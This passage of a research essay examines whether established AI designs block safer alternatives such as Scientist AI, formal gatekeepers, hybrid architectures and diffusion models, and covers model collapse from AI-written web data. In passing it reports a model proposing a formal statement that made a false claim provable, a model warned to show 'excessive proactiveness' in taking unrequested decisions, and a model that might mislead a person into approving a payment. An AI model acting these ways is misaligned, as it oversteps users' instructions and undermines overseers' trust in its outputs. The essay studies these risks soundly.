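To define R, they group possible models by how well each one meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous models in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many false assurances of safety that fit together, which a model is unlikely to produce by chance. They expect C to be modest because nothing in the training favours such a model.

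The main objection is that these are expectations. The inequality is reassuring only if C × R is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is, but they have not measured C or R in a trained model. They say what the labelling step must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. They also acknowledge that a model might hold beliefs it cannot express in words. Their argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that someone builds on top of the model.

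Most companies want to sell agents. "That's where they can make the fast buck," Bengio said at Davos, as quoted by Fortune (2026). In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), he described a way to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which action would probably achieve a user's goal safely. He expects similar guarantees to hold for such an agent, but the published proof does not cover it.

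### Formal safety guarantees

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a precisely stated property under stated assumptions. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to give AI the kind of quantitative guarantees that people expect in nuclear power and passenger aviation. An AI "gatekeeper" would use mathematical models of the world to check what other AI systems propose to do. For example, experts might write down how an electricity network behaves and which conditions it must never enter. The gatekeeper would approve a plan only with a proof that the plan avoids those conditions.

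This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI that made the plan, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. But the proof applies only to the mathematical model of the network. If the experts left the effect of a heatwave on the cables out of the model, a plan with a valid proof could still cause a blackout. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore treats the match between the verified model and the real system as a key test of such evidence.

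ARIA originally hoped its programme would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it planned to award £18 million to a nonprofit to develop the necessary machine learning. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped the selection because it expected companies' most advanced models to supply many of those capabilities soon anyway. ARIA is still building mathematical tools for checking AI and, according to its *Safeguarded AI* update, expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

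This resembles facilitation, since the incumbent models reduced what developers had to build for a safer approach. Those models may still prevent it from becoming the normal way of deploying AI.

### Narrow services and interpretable models

A hospital could use separate narrow services to read scans, book appointments and order supplies instead of one general agent. In 2019 the engineer K. Eric Drexler described an economy of such systems as "comprehensive AI services". The ways Bengio and colleagues list to make AI less dangerous include limiting a system's knowledge, what it can do and how far ahead it can plan. A scan reader with no knowledge of computer networks is unlikely to break into one, and its operators can test it thoroughly on its single task.

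Coordinating the services is difficult because using a general agent to direct them would bring back the original risk, while using people would mean the hospital pays for more staff time and waits longer for results. A group of individually safe systems may also be unsafe as a whole. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether their own guarantee would hold when several Scientist AIs interact. Narrow systems are already common, but it is uncertain whether a collection of them could match a general agent.

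A different approach is to build models whose reasoning people can follow. A bank employee, for example, can read every step of a small decision tree for approving loans. The Scientist AI design would make the reasoning of large models partly readable. When a question is hard, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, and the main model assigns each one a probability and combines them into an answer. A reader can inspect these statements, and the answer depends on them.

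But each probability still comes from a neural network that is hard to interpret, so people may be able to read the chain of statements without understanding the judgements behind it. Requiring every part to be readable could also make the model less accurate. Bengio expects his design to be more accurate, because he thinks a model that has learned what causes what should cope better with unfamiliar situations, but only a comparison of trained models can settle the question.

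### What each design needs to enter

To compete with general agents, each design needs at least the following:

| Design | Computing hardware | Training data | Performance | Compatible tools | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Large clusters of the chips that current models use | Mostly existing text, labelled as claims or facts | Good enough to judge the plans of strong agents | Labelling software and a connection to existing agents | Firms that want an independent check on their agents |
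| Formal guarantees | Computing power to search for proofs | Expert models of each field of use | Must approve most useful plans quickly | Specification languages and proof checkers | Operators for whom failure is very costly |
| Narrow services | Modest for each service | Good examples of each task | The collection must rival one general agent | Shared interfaces between services | Organizations that accept more coordination for tighter limits |
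| Interpretable models | Chips that run their structure efficiently | Possibly data labelled with human concepts | Close to that of opaque models | Software for inspecting the reasoning | Organizations that must justify decisions |

Scientist AI has the easiest start in some respects because, according to 80,000 Hours, it can reuse transformers (the architecture of most current language models), the standard training algorithm and much of the same training data. Money is a greater obstacle, since LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the design, had raised about $35 million by the spring of 2026, while training a model at the scale of the leading companies would cost billions. Critics quoted in the same interview summary think Scientist AI may come too late to matter.

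LawZero plans to begin with a guardrail for other companies' agents, which is easier for buyers to adopt because they can keep their current systems. But Scientist AI's success as a guardrail would be little evidence that it could displace agents, since that role exists only because agents do.

### Losing on merit and losing through order

Suppose hospitals are choosing software to run their wards. By itself, a general agent is worth 10 to a hospital. Whichever design becomes established first gains a further 2, because staff know how to use it and other software works with it. These figures are invented. The outcome depends on what the safer design is worth by itself:

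| | General agent comes first | Safer design comes first |
|---|---|---|
| **Safer design worth 7** | Agent wins, 12 to 7 | Agent wins, 10 to 9 |
| **Safer design worth 9** | Agent wins, 12 to 9 | Safer design wins, 11 to 10 |

A safer design worth 7 would lose to the agent even if it were released earlier, because hospitals judge it to be the worse product. A safer design worth 9 loses only if it comes second. The agent is still slightly better for the hospital, but by less than the advantage of being established. A priority effect can therefore shut out a safer design even when that design is not the better product.

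If general agents come first, then in both cases they sell and the safer design does not. Sales figures alone therefore cannot show what would have happened if the safer design had come first.

To test whether the Scientist AI method predicts as well as existing ones, LawZero plans to train small models with it from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. If the Scientist AI models predict much worse, the design would probably have lost even without its rivals' head start. If they do equally well and still attract no buyers, lack of ability would be a poor explanation. However, a method that works in small models may fail in large ones, and buyers also care about price and convenience.

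Other evidence would have to come from buyers. New hospitals with no software installed would give up less by choosing the safer design than hospitals that already run the agent. If the new hospitals choose it and similar older ones do not, switching costs are probably holding it back. If neither group chooses it, the cause is less clear, because new hospitals may hire nurses who learned to use the agent elsewhere. If sales jumped after the release of a converter that let the safer design work with the agent's tools, that would suggest that incumbency had been the obstacle.

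The strongest evidence that order decided the outcome would be a region or industry where the safer design came first and kept its position after the agent arrived. A researcher would still have to check that buyers there did not simply care more about safety or face stricter rules. Without such a comparison, the claim is a guess about what would have happened if the safer design had come first.

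### Would developers adopt a safer method late?

If the safer design were worth 13 to a hospital, it would beat even an established agent, 13 to 12. Optimists can argue that a clearly superior safe method would be in this position. Developers often train new models, and they could change the method without asking customers to learn a new product. Making a model safer might not even reduce its performance. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that Scientist AI involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it might reason better than current models. If so, even a company with no interest in safety would want it.

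His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was sceptical, because companies that believed this would already be investing in the method. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their existing work. The mathematics appeared in July 2026, so the first explanation will weaken if companies continue to ignore the method. Competition is a real obstacle to late adoption because, as Wiblin pointed out, a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to an unproven method would fall behind if the method failed. A company that was already losing would risk less, so a weaker competitor might be the first to adopt a late design.

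Optimists also have to explain why anyone would accept a less useful system to make other people safer. Suppose the established agent is worth 12 to the hospital and the safer design is worth 9, but the safer design also spares people elsewhere harm worth 4, perhaps because it never damages other organizations' computers. Switching would benefit society overall, since the safer design's total value is 13, but the hospital compares 9 with 12 and keeps the established agent. Developers face similar incentives. Bengio compares their race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company or country gains by cutting corners on safety, although all would be better off if none did.

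This problem is distinct from a priority effect, though the two can combine. If the safer design were worth 7 to the hospital and 6 to other people, it would lose even if it launched first. The remedy would be to make hospitals or developers pay for the harm. If it were worth 9 to the hospital and 4 to other people, either launching first or a rule that made the hospital pay for harm to others would be enough.

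### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A safety method that takes too much work today may become practical later. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that formal verification, which means proving properties of software mathematically, once took experts years. In October 2026 the company reported that its Claude model had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

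Anthropic and its partner Theorem began with fuzz tests, programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A test can show only that the inputs it tried were harmless. The project turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and a small trusted program within the proof checker Rocq verified them. Claude also patched bugs it found.

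The work took a few weeks and covered 239 of these test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude failed to produce proofs for some other programs. The proofs assume a simplified computer that runs one thread at a time, and do not rule out other kinds of bugs.

For comparison, specialists spent years verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines. But the contrast exaggerates the saving, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, which is much more than not crashing. In a second project, which involved more demanding properties, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove that the code behind the messaging app Signal keeps messages secret and authenticates users, among other things.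 The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people need to trust only the proof checker and the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions on which the proof rests.

Incumbent AI systems have therefore made one safety method much cheaper. In the hospital example, falling costs could raise a safer design's value from 7 to 9, or even 13. A design that loses on merit today might later lose only because it is late, or not lose at all. But the makers of general agents can use the same cheap proofs, so the saving does not automatically favour a rival.

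None of these proofs verifies how an AI model behaves. The software that runs a language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. Engineers might prove that this software never crashes and always gets the arithmetic right. But what the model writes depends on the numbers it learned in training, so it can still write something false even when the arithmetic is correct.

Verification also needs an exact statement to prove. "The program does not crash" is easy to state exactly, but "the assistant does not mislead patients" is not. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it seems impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should name the properties proved instead of calling software "verified". He adds that correctness is hardest to define in the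 parts of a program closest to its users, and users interact with an AI model directly through conversation.

An AI that writes both the statement and its proof can prove the wrong thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave an AI the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI translated the claim into formal language but specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Anthropic's project reduced this danger by taking its statements from existing tests, but no comparable tests define honest behaviour.

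Proofs can still guarantee limits on what a model can do. For instance, engineers could prove that the software around an agent never sends a payment without a person's approval, whatever the model writes. That proof would hold even if the model had misled the person into approving the payment.

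## Model architectures, chips and software

Scientist AI could run on the same architecture as today's language models, but a model whose reasoning people can read throughout might need a different one. Any new architecture has to compete with the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most language models still use in some form. Engineers have been adapting chips, software and training methods to it ever since.

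### What a transformer does

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next one. To do this well, it has to work out which earlier tokens matter. In "The nurse lost her keys", for instance, "her" probably refers to the nurse. A transformer handles this with a step called attention. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, and then combines them:

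output for token i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here qᵢ is the query of token i, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j (an earlier token or token i itself), and d is the number of entries in the query. The weights w add up to 1. If "nurse" gets a weight of 0.8 when the model processes "her", the output consists mostly of the value for "nurse". A second step, the feed-forward block, then transforms the result for each token separately. The model repeats both steps in dozens of layers.

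During training the text is already complete, so a computer can calculate these outputs for all tokens at once by multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are good at this because they contain thousands of small processors that do the same arithmetic in parallel. A classical recurrent network, the transformer's main predecessor, updates a memory after each token and needs the updated memory to process the next one. It therefore has to process tokens one at a time, which would leave much of a GPU unused.

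Transformers need a lot of computation and memory when texts are long. A text of 1,000 tokens contains about half a million pairs of tokens to compare, and one of 2,000 tokens contains about two million. While generating text, the model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory.

### From a good fit to a feedback loop

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how an architecture's fit with existing chips can reinforce itself. An architecture that trains efficiently attracts larger models, better software, more benchmarks and more investment. Chipmakers then have a reason to speed up the operations it uses most, and programmers write faster code for those operations, such as FlashAttention (2022), which speeds up attention on GPUs. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) adds that engineers' existing skills, code and production systems influence which kinds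 of AI succeed. This feedback is a case of increasing returns, and it resembles niche modification because the transformer's success changes the conditions that later architectures face.

Hooker (2020) had already called part of this process the hardware lottery. An idea wins when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out many of its key ideas by the 1980s, but ordinary processors (CPUs), designed to carry out instructions largely in sequence, trained large networks too slowly. Demand for video games paid for the development of GPUs. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

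This history shows that hardware can delay a good idea for decades, but it isn't an example of a priority effect between AI designs. The CPUs that held neural networks back were built for other software, not for a rival kind of AI, and the delay ended because of an invention from outside the field. Hooker's concern about the present is closer to lock-in. A new chip takes years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, so companies prefer to build chips for architectures that already have many users. As those chips become more specialized, trying a different architecture costs more.

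The most widely used chips are still fairly general. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), GPUs remain the default for training because of their software and flexibility, while more specialized chips risk tying buyers to one supplier. Tesla wound down Dojo, its specialized computer, in 2025. As long as developers train on GPUs, a new architecture doesn't have to resemble a transformer if it is good at large parallel calculations.

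### Has AI research narrowed?

If the feedback loop were holding back alternatives, researchers should be studying fewer of them. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, first released in 2020, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) looked for this in 1.84 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review). They identified the AI papers by subject labels and vocabulary, then used software to sort the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics. They measured diversity in three ways: how evenly papers were spread over the topics, how much the topics differed from one another, and a combination of the two.

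By the first and third measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) spread to new problems, but stopped rising in about 2017. Some versions of the analysis showed a later decline, but the main result was stagnation.

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with company authors to papers without them. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers, the company papers were less diverse by every measure and received about twice as many citations on average (26 compared with 14). The evidence was weaker when the team compared individual organizations and adjusted for how much each had published. Only five of 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other institutions were statistically clear, although all five indicated narrower research at companies. The team acknowledges that even a clear difference would not show that companies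 had narrowed the work of others. They add that some diversity may have little value, for example if researchers keep using old methods because they lack the skills or equipment for new ones.

Newer studies disagree, partly because they measure different things:

- *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) finds that AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. Of about 919,000 moves by researchers from one subfield to another, 54% were into AI.
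- *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) follows papers at five AI venues. At one of them, papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 445 a year after 2022, while the number on machine translation levelled off.
- *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that computer-science papers have become more alike as the field gathers around deep learning and generative AI. Physics and mathematics papers have not.
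- *Paper Espresso* (2026) concludes that AI research is broadening. Its measure of diversity, Shannon entropy, has stayed at about 7.9 bits, which is equivalent to roughly 240 equally common topics.

These results are compatible, because computer science can narrow toward AI while AI itself continues to produce new topics. But none of the studies counts architectures, and a field could cover 240 topics with transformers alone. *Paper Espresso* shows how the main architecture can change within a topic that survives. In papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, mentions have shifted from an older architecture called the U-Net to the transformer. Studying rival architectures is a more useful way to find out whether transformers exclude them.

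### The return of recurrence

Recurrent networks have come back in a form that suits GPUs. State-space models such as Mamba, and related layers such as Gated DeltaNet, still read text into a memory of fixed size, but they update it with simpler operations that a GPU can carry out in parallel during training. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for a text of 32,000 tokens, one standard attention layer needs 512 mebibytes of memory, while one Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1. But a small memory cannot hold every detail, so these models are worse at copying or recalling exact passages. Hybrids combine recurrent layers with some attention layers, which can look up individual earlier tokens.

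Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, tested the hybrid against a transformer of nearly the same size. They took the institute's Olmo 3 model, which has about seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. They trained the new model on up to six trillion tokens, with settings as close to the original as possible. The hybrid needed 49% fewer tokens than the transformer to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On RULER, which tests how well a model finds and uses information in long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and the transformer 70.9. A newer method of adapting the hybrid to long texts raised its score to 85.0.

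They also trained smaller models from scratch to compare the ingredients. At about one billion parameters, the average prediction errors across mathematics, code and question answering were:

| Architecture | Share of attention layers | Error (bits per byte, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 | 0% | 0.718 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0% | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 25% | 0.669 |

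Gated DeltaNet beat the transformer at all seven sizes tested, even without any attention, though the differences were small and the models being compared were not exactly the same size. This is evidence against a strong form of lock-in, because every model used settings chosen for a transformer, so any bias from those settings should have favoured the transformer.

Attention still seems useful in its own right. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model with about as many parameters and training tokens as the hybrid, scored 4.7 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, compared with 86.4 for the hybrid. This comparison is less fair because Falcon Mamba's developers used different data and may not have prepared it for such long texts. But it fits the theory that a fixed memory loses details. If so, developers keep some attention layers because they work, not only out of habit.

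### What switching cost the Olmo team

The clearest signs of incumbency appeared after the main training. The team trained the hybrid with nearly the same procedure it had used to turn Olmo 3 into an assistant. The hybrid kept its lead in knowledge, scoring 73.6 on MMLU to the transformer's 69.1, but it scored 10.2 on a set of competition mathematics problems from 2025, half the transformer's 20.4.

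The hybrid also had a software problem. With a standard speed optimization turned on, it could write about 3,000 tokens a second after a context of 4,000 tokens, compared with about 2,200 for the transformer. But small rounding errors built up in its memory, and its test scores fell sharply. Turning the optimization off restored the scores but cut the speed to about 1,500 tokens a second. Programmers later recovered much of this loss by improving the software, so at least part of the disadvantage was temporary.

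The hybrid may have scored poorly in mathematics because it is worse at long reasoning, or because the team developed the procedure on a transformer. Merrill and colleagues expect that adapting the training data would help, but they have not shown it. An experiment like those with nectar microbes could test which explanation is right. Researchers would develop one procedure on the transformer and another on the hybrid, then apply both procedures to both models. If each model did best with its own procedure, the order of development would matter. If the transformer scored higher with both procedures, that would suggest it is better at the task.

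### Hybrids in large models

Developers have already released models with fewer attention layers, without waiting for such an experiment. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model released in February 2026, uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, according to SemiAnalysis. Its smaller Qwen3.8 model from August has 48 recurrent layers and 16 attention layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, also uses full attention in only about a quarter of its layers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Moonshot reports that the model gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing power as its predecessor (Kimi, 2026), but this figure reflects several other changes as well as the new layers.

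Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, has adopted hybrids too. Its Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba and attention to process text quickly and handle contexts of up to a million tokens (NVIDIA, 2025). The largest has 550 billion parameters (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). Nvidia is therefore using its chips to train a partial replacement for the transformer, the architecture those chips supposedly lock in.

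This does not show that hybrids have become the standard design. OpenAI's open-weight model uses attention throughout. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the architectures of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models are transformers, hybrids or something else. At its release, Kimi K3 trailed the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but we can infer little about the models' layers from a comparison of whole products.

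### Writing many words at once

Diffusion language models change a different part of the incumbent design. Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills in several at a time. Open models of this type reportedly run about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive ones at similar accuracy, and commercial systems reportedly run up to ten times as fast.

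*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warned that chips optimized for transformers might lead developers to neglect this approach, but current chips may suit it rather well. An Nvidia H100 can do about 300 calculations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. When a model writes one token at a time for a few users, the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Filling in 32 tokens together lets them do more calculations per fetch.

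The computing power needed for training has been a more serious obstacle. An influential 2025 study estimated that a diffusion model needs 16 times as much as an autoregressive model to predict text equally well. To check this figure, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models with up to two billion parameters each for *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. Their basic diffusion model needed 17.8 times as much computing power as an autoregressive model under the old scoring method, which tests a model as if it filled in blanks in random order. In use, the model first fills in the blanks it is most confident about. Scored in that order, it needed 12.8 times as much.

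Changes to the model reduced the gap further. Current diffusion models usually write text in blocks, finishing one before they start the next. With blocks of 32 tokens and a network structure that needs less compute, the multiple fell to 7.8. With blocks of eight it was 4.6, and with blocks of four it was 3.0. But smaller blocks leave fewer tokens to write in parallel, and a model with blocks of one token would be autoregressive, so part of the improvement comes from making diffusion models more like the established autoregressive design.

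A threefold or eightfold cost is a real disadvantage, whichever approach came first. Whether it is decisive depends on how much people use the model. Suppose blocks of eight make training 4.6 times as expensive, and writing 2.5 times as fast makes each answer cost 40% as much. If T is the cost of training the autoregressive model and S is the cost of running it, the diffusion model is cheaper overall when

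4.6T + 0.4S < T + S

which means that S must be more than six times T. A company might reach this point with a popular product but not with an experimental one. This gives the incumbent an advantage, since a new approach seldom begins with many users. The old estimate of 16 may also have discouraged companies from trying, although nobody has measured how many it deterred.

### Displaced or absorbed?

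All the models that Wang and colleagues trained, including the diffusion models, were transformers, so diffusion could replace generating text one token at a time without replacing the transformer. Hybrid models replace most of the attention layers but keep the feed-forward blocks and the overall arrangement of layers. Merrill and colleagues could exchange one type of layer for the other with only small adjustments to the rest of the model.

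"Absorbed" therefore describes the hybrids so far better than "displaced", though this depends partly on how a transformer is defined. Qwen3.5 is already three-quarters something else if attention is what makes a model a transformer, but it is a modified transformer if the whole stack of layers counts. Under either definition, a late idea can enter as a component and spread through products that people already use.

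If the share of attention layers in leading models fell from a quarter to zero, attention would have been displaced. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, hybrids with one attention layer in eight did about as well as those with one in four at small sizes but slightly worse at larger ones, which suggests that attention will keep a role for now. Research on purely recurrent models continues, however, and *Mamba-3* (2026) reports strong results both with and without attention layers.

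New products are weak evidence about whether early designs persist. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) reviews ten open-weight architectures from January and February 2026 alone. Yet in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka also finds that models from 2024 and 2025 look surprisingly similar in structure to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Companies replaced their models many times in those years, while the basic design changed slowly. Similarly, in Fukami and Nakajima's simulations, differences between plant communities could outlast the individual plants.

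The evidence so far fits delay better than permanent exclusion, though the delay is hard to measure. The transformer dominated for about eight years before hybrids appeared in very large models, but researchers also had to invent the newer recurrent layers during that time. Current chips do seem to exclude any architecture that cannot use parallel calculation. Recurrence returned only after researchers had found a version that could be computed in parallel. Nobody has tested at large scale how well the architectures that are still excluded would perform on chips built for them.

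### Architecture and safety

None of these comparisons shows that the transformer has kept out a safer architecture. Merrill and colleagues say they have not considered how switching to a hybrid model affects safety, and suggest testing whether hybrids behave differently in safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues compare the cost and accuracy of diffusion models but do not examine whether people can understand or control them.

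A new architecture could be easier or harder to inspect. In an attention layer, researchers can see how much weight the model gives to each earlier token, although this is only a partial clue to its reasoning. A recurrent layer mixes everything it has read into one table of numbers, so researchers would need other methods to find out what it has kept. A diffusion model may write the end of a sentence before the beginning, which could make its reasoning harder to follow with a monitor designed to read text in order. But a smaller memory might leave researchers with less to search. They would have to compare trained models to find out which of these effects matters most.

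The transformer's persistence may even help safety, because researchers have had years to develop ways of inspecting it. If developers changed architectures every year, safety researchers would have to adapt their tools each time. Lock-in would be harmful if a safer design needed an architecture that current chips run badly. That could be true of some interpretable models, but probably not of Scientist AI.

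Changing the architecture also leaves much of a design unchanged. The arguments for safer designs are mostly about how developers train a model and how much they let it do without approval. Kimi K3 has a new kind of attention, but Moonshot's announcement warns that the model may show "excessive proactiveness" by making unexpected decisions for a user when instructions are unclear. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasized long and difficult tasks, not to the new layers.

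## Training data altered by earlier AI systems

Earlier models have already changed the data that a new model learns from, whatever its architecture, in at least four ways. People publish text that models have written, and developers later collect it from the web. Developers also use models to write training material, called synthetic data. In distillation, they train a new model to imitate an older one's outputs. Journalists, novelists and researchers also write about how AI systems behave, so a new model learns from descriptions of its predecessors.

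These routes resemble niche modification, because the altered data remain even if a company withdraws the model that altered them. But they would produce a priority effect between designs only if the changes hurt a late design more than they hurt new versions of the established one.

### How much of the web AI has written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training. The pages came from 71 scans between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

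The estimate relies on two detectors. One is a language model trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing, and the other measures how predictable a text is to existing language models. Both make mistakes, and the team measured how often. Scans from before 2022 contain almost no AI text, so nearly every page flagged there is a false alarm. The main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English pages in those scans and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. It caught about 72% of English texts known to come from AI, but only 36% of those in other languages.

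In its simplest form, the correction for these errors is:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the detector flagged 20% of English pages, for example, the true share would be (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 23%. Visokay and colleagues used a version of this formula with separate error rates for different kinds of page. They give a range of 22.9 to 24.4%, which may be too narrow. The non-English test texts came from models from around 2023 and included no French, Spanish or Japanese.

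Pew Research Center (2026), in *How much of the internet is written with AI*, ran Open Pangram on 490,000 English pages from the same archive. About 10% of its July 2026 sample showed strong signs of AI authorship, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% for English pages alone. Detector error is unlikely to explain the gap, since correcting for it with the formula above would lower Pew's figure only to about 8%. More likely, the figures differ because Visokay and colleagues also counted pages that AI had only edited.

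Estimates for new pages are higher. Pew Research Center found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the marketing agency Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles and found that AI has written about half of new ones since early 2025, with little growth. The three detectors Graphite tested wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT.

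AI text is most common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked domains and 11.6% of pages on the most-linked ones. The share is about 6% on government and university sites. These figures don't measure the share of AI text in a model's training data, because developers choose which pages to use.

### When models learn from models

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to a process called model collapse. In a series of small language models, each trained on text from the one before, rare kinds of text disappeared and the models' output became narrower.

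Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 stories, one of which takes place at sea, and the model learns to write sea stories 1% of the time. If it writes 100 new stories, the chance that none takes place at sea is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If none does, a second model trained only on the new stories would never write about the sea, and neither would its successors. If the developer instead added the new stories to the old ones, the 200 stories would still include at least one sea story.

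The table extends this example over many generations. Diversity here means the chance that, of two stories a model writes, one takes place at sea and the other on land. The figures are averages, as a percentage of the original diversity:

| Generations | Each batch of 100 replaces the last | Only model-written stories, but 100 more each time | Batches of 100 accumulate alongside the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
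| 10 | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 96% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 94% | 99% |

When each batch replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of variance through random error. If the batches accumulate instead, the first model-written batch makes up half of the data when it is added, the second a third, and so on. Each batch adds variance in proportion to the square of its share, so the total is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., which stays below 0.65 of what one generation adds under replacement. In the middle column, the total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows slowly but without limit.

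Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found the same contrast in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, then proved a similar result for simple linear models to explain it. They trained each language model on short children's stories, had it write a new set of the same size, and trained the next model on either the new stories alone or the old and new together. Replacing the old stories made every later model worse at predicting the original kind of story, while keeping them let the models stay as good or improve. Using more stories when all of them were synthetic slowed the decline but did not stop it.

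In a parallel experiment with images of faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories in the language experiment, so it compared keeping and discarding older models' text, not human writing.

Later theory helps explain when accumulation works. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the human share of the data shrinks toward zero, provided the samples are large enough. When those assumptions fail, collapse can be arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model in such a network can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing, as long as the models it learns from draw on stable sources.

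*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic theoretical result, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that researchers use the word for several different failures, sometimes within one paper. A model that stops improving may still be far more useful than one that writes nonsense.

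The web is closer to the accumulating case, since many old pages survive and people keep writing new ones. Human writing brings back things that models have stopped producing, much as immigration from outside a habitat brings back lost species. The loss of rare cases could still matter in specialized fields where developers have little fresh data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) found that medical reports became less varied when models learned from synthetic reports alone for five generations.

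It is also unclear whether model collapse would favour the incumbent design, because new general agents and new safer models would draw on the same web. Scientist AI might be more vulnerable, since it has to explain why an author wrote each sentence, and the reason for AI text may lie in someone's instructions to a model. It might instead be less vulnerable, because its developers already plan to label most of its training text as claims. Researchers could test this by training small models of both designs on a web crawl from 2021 and another from 2026.

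### Traits that pass through numbers

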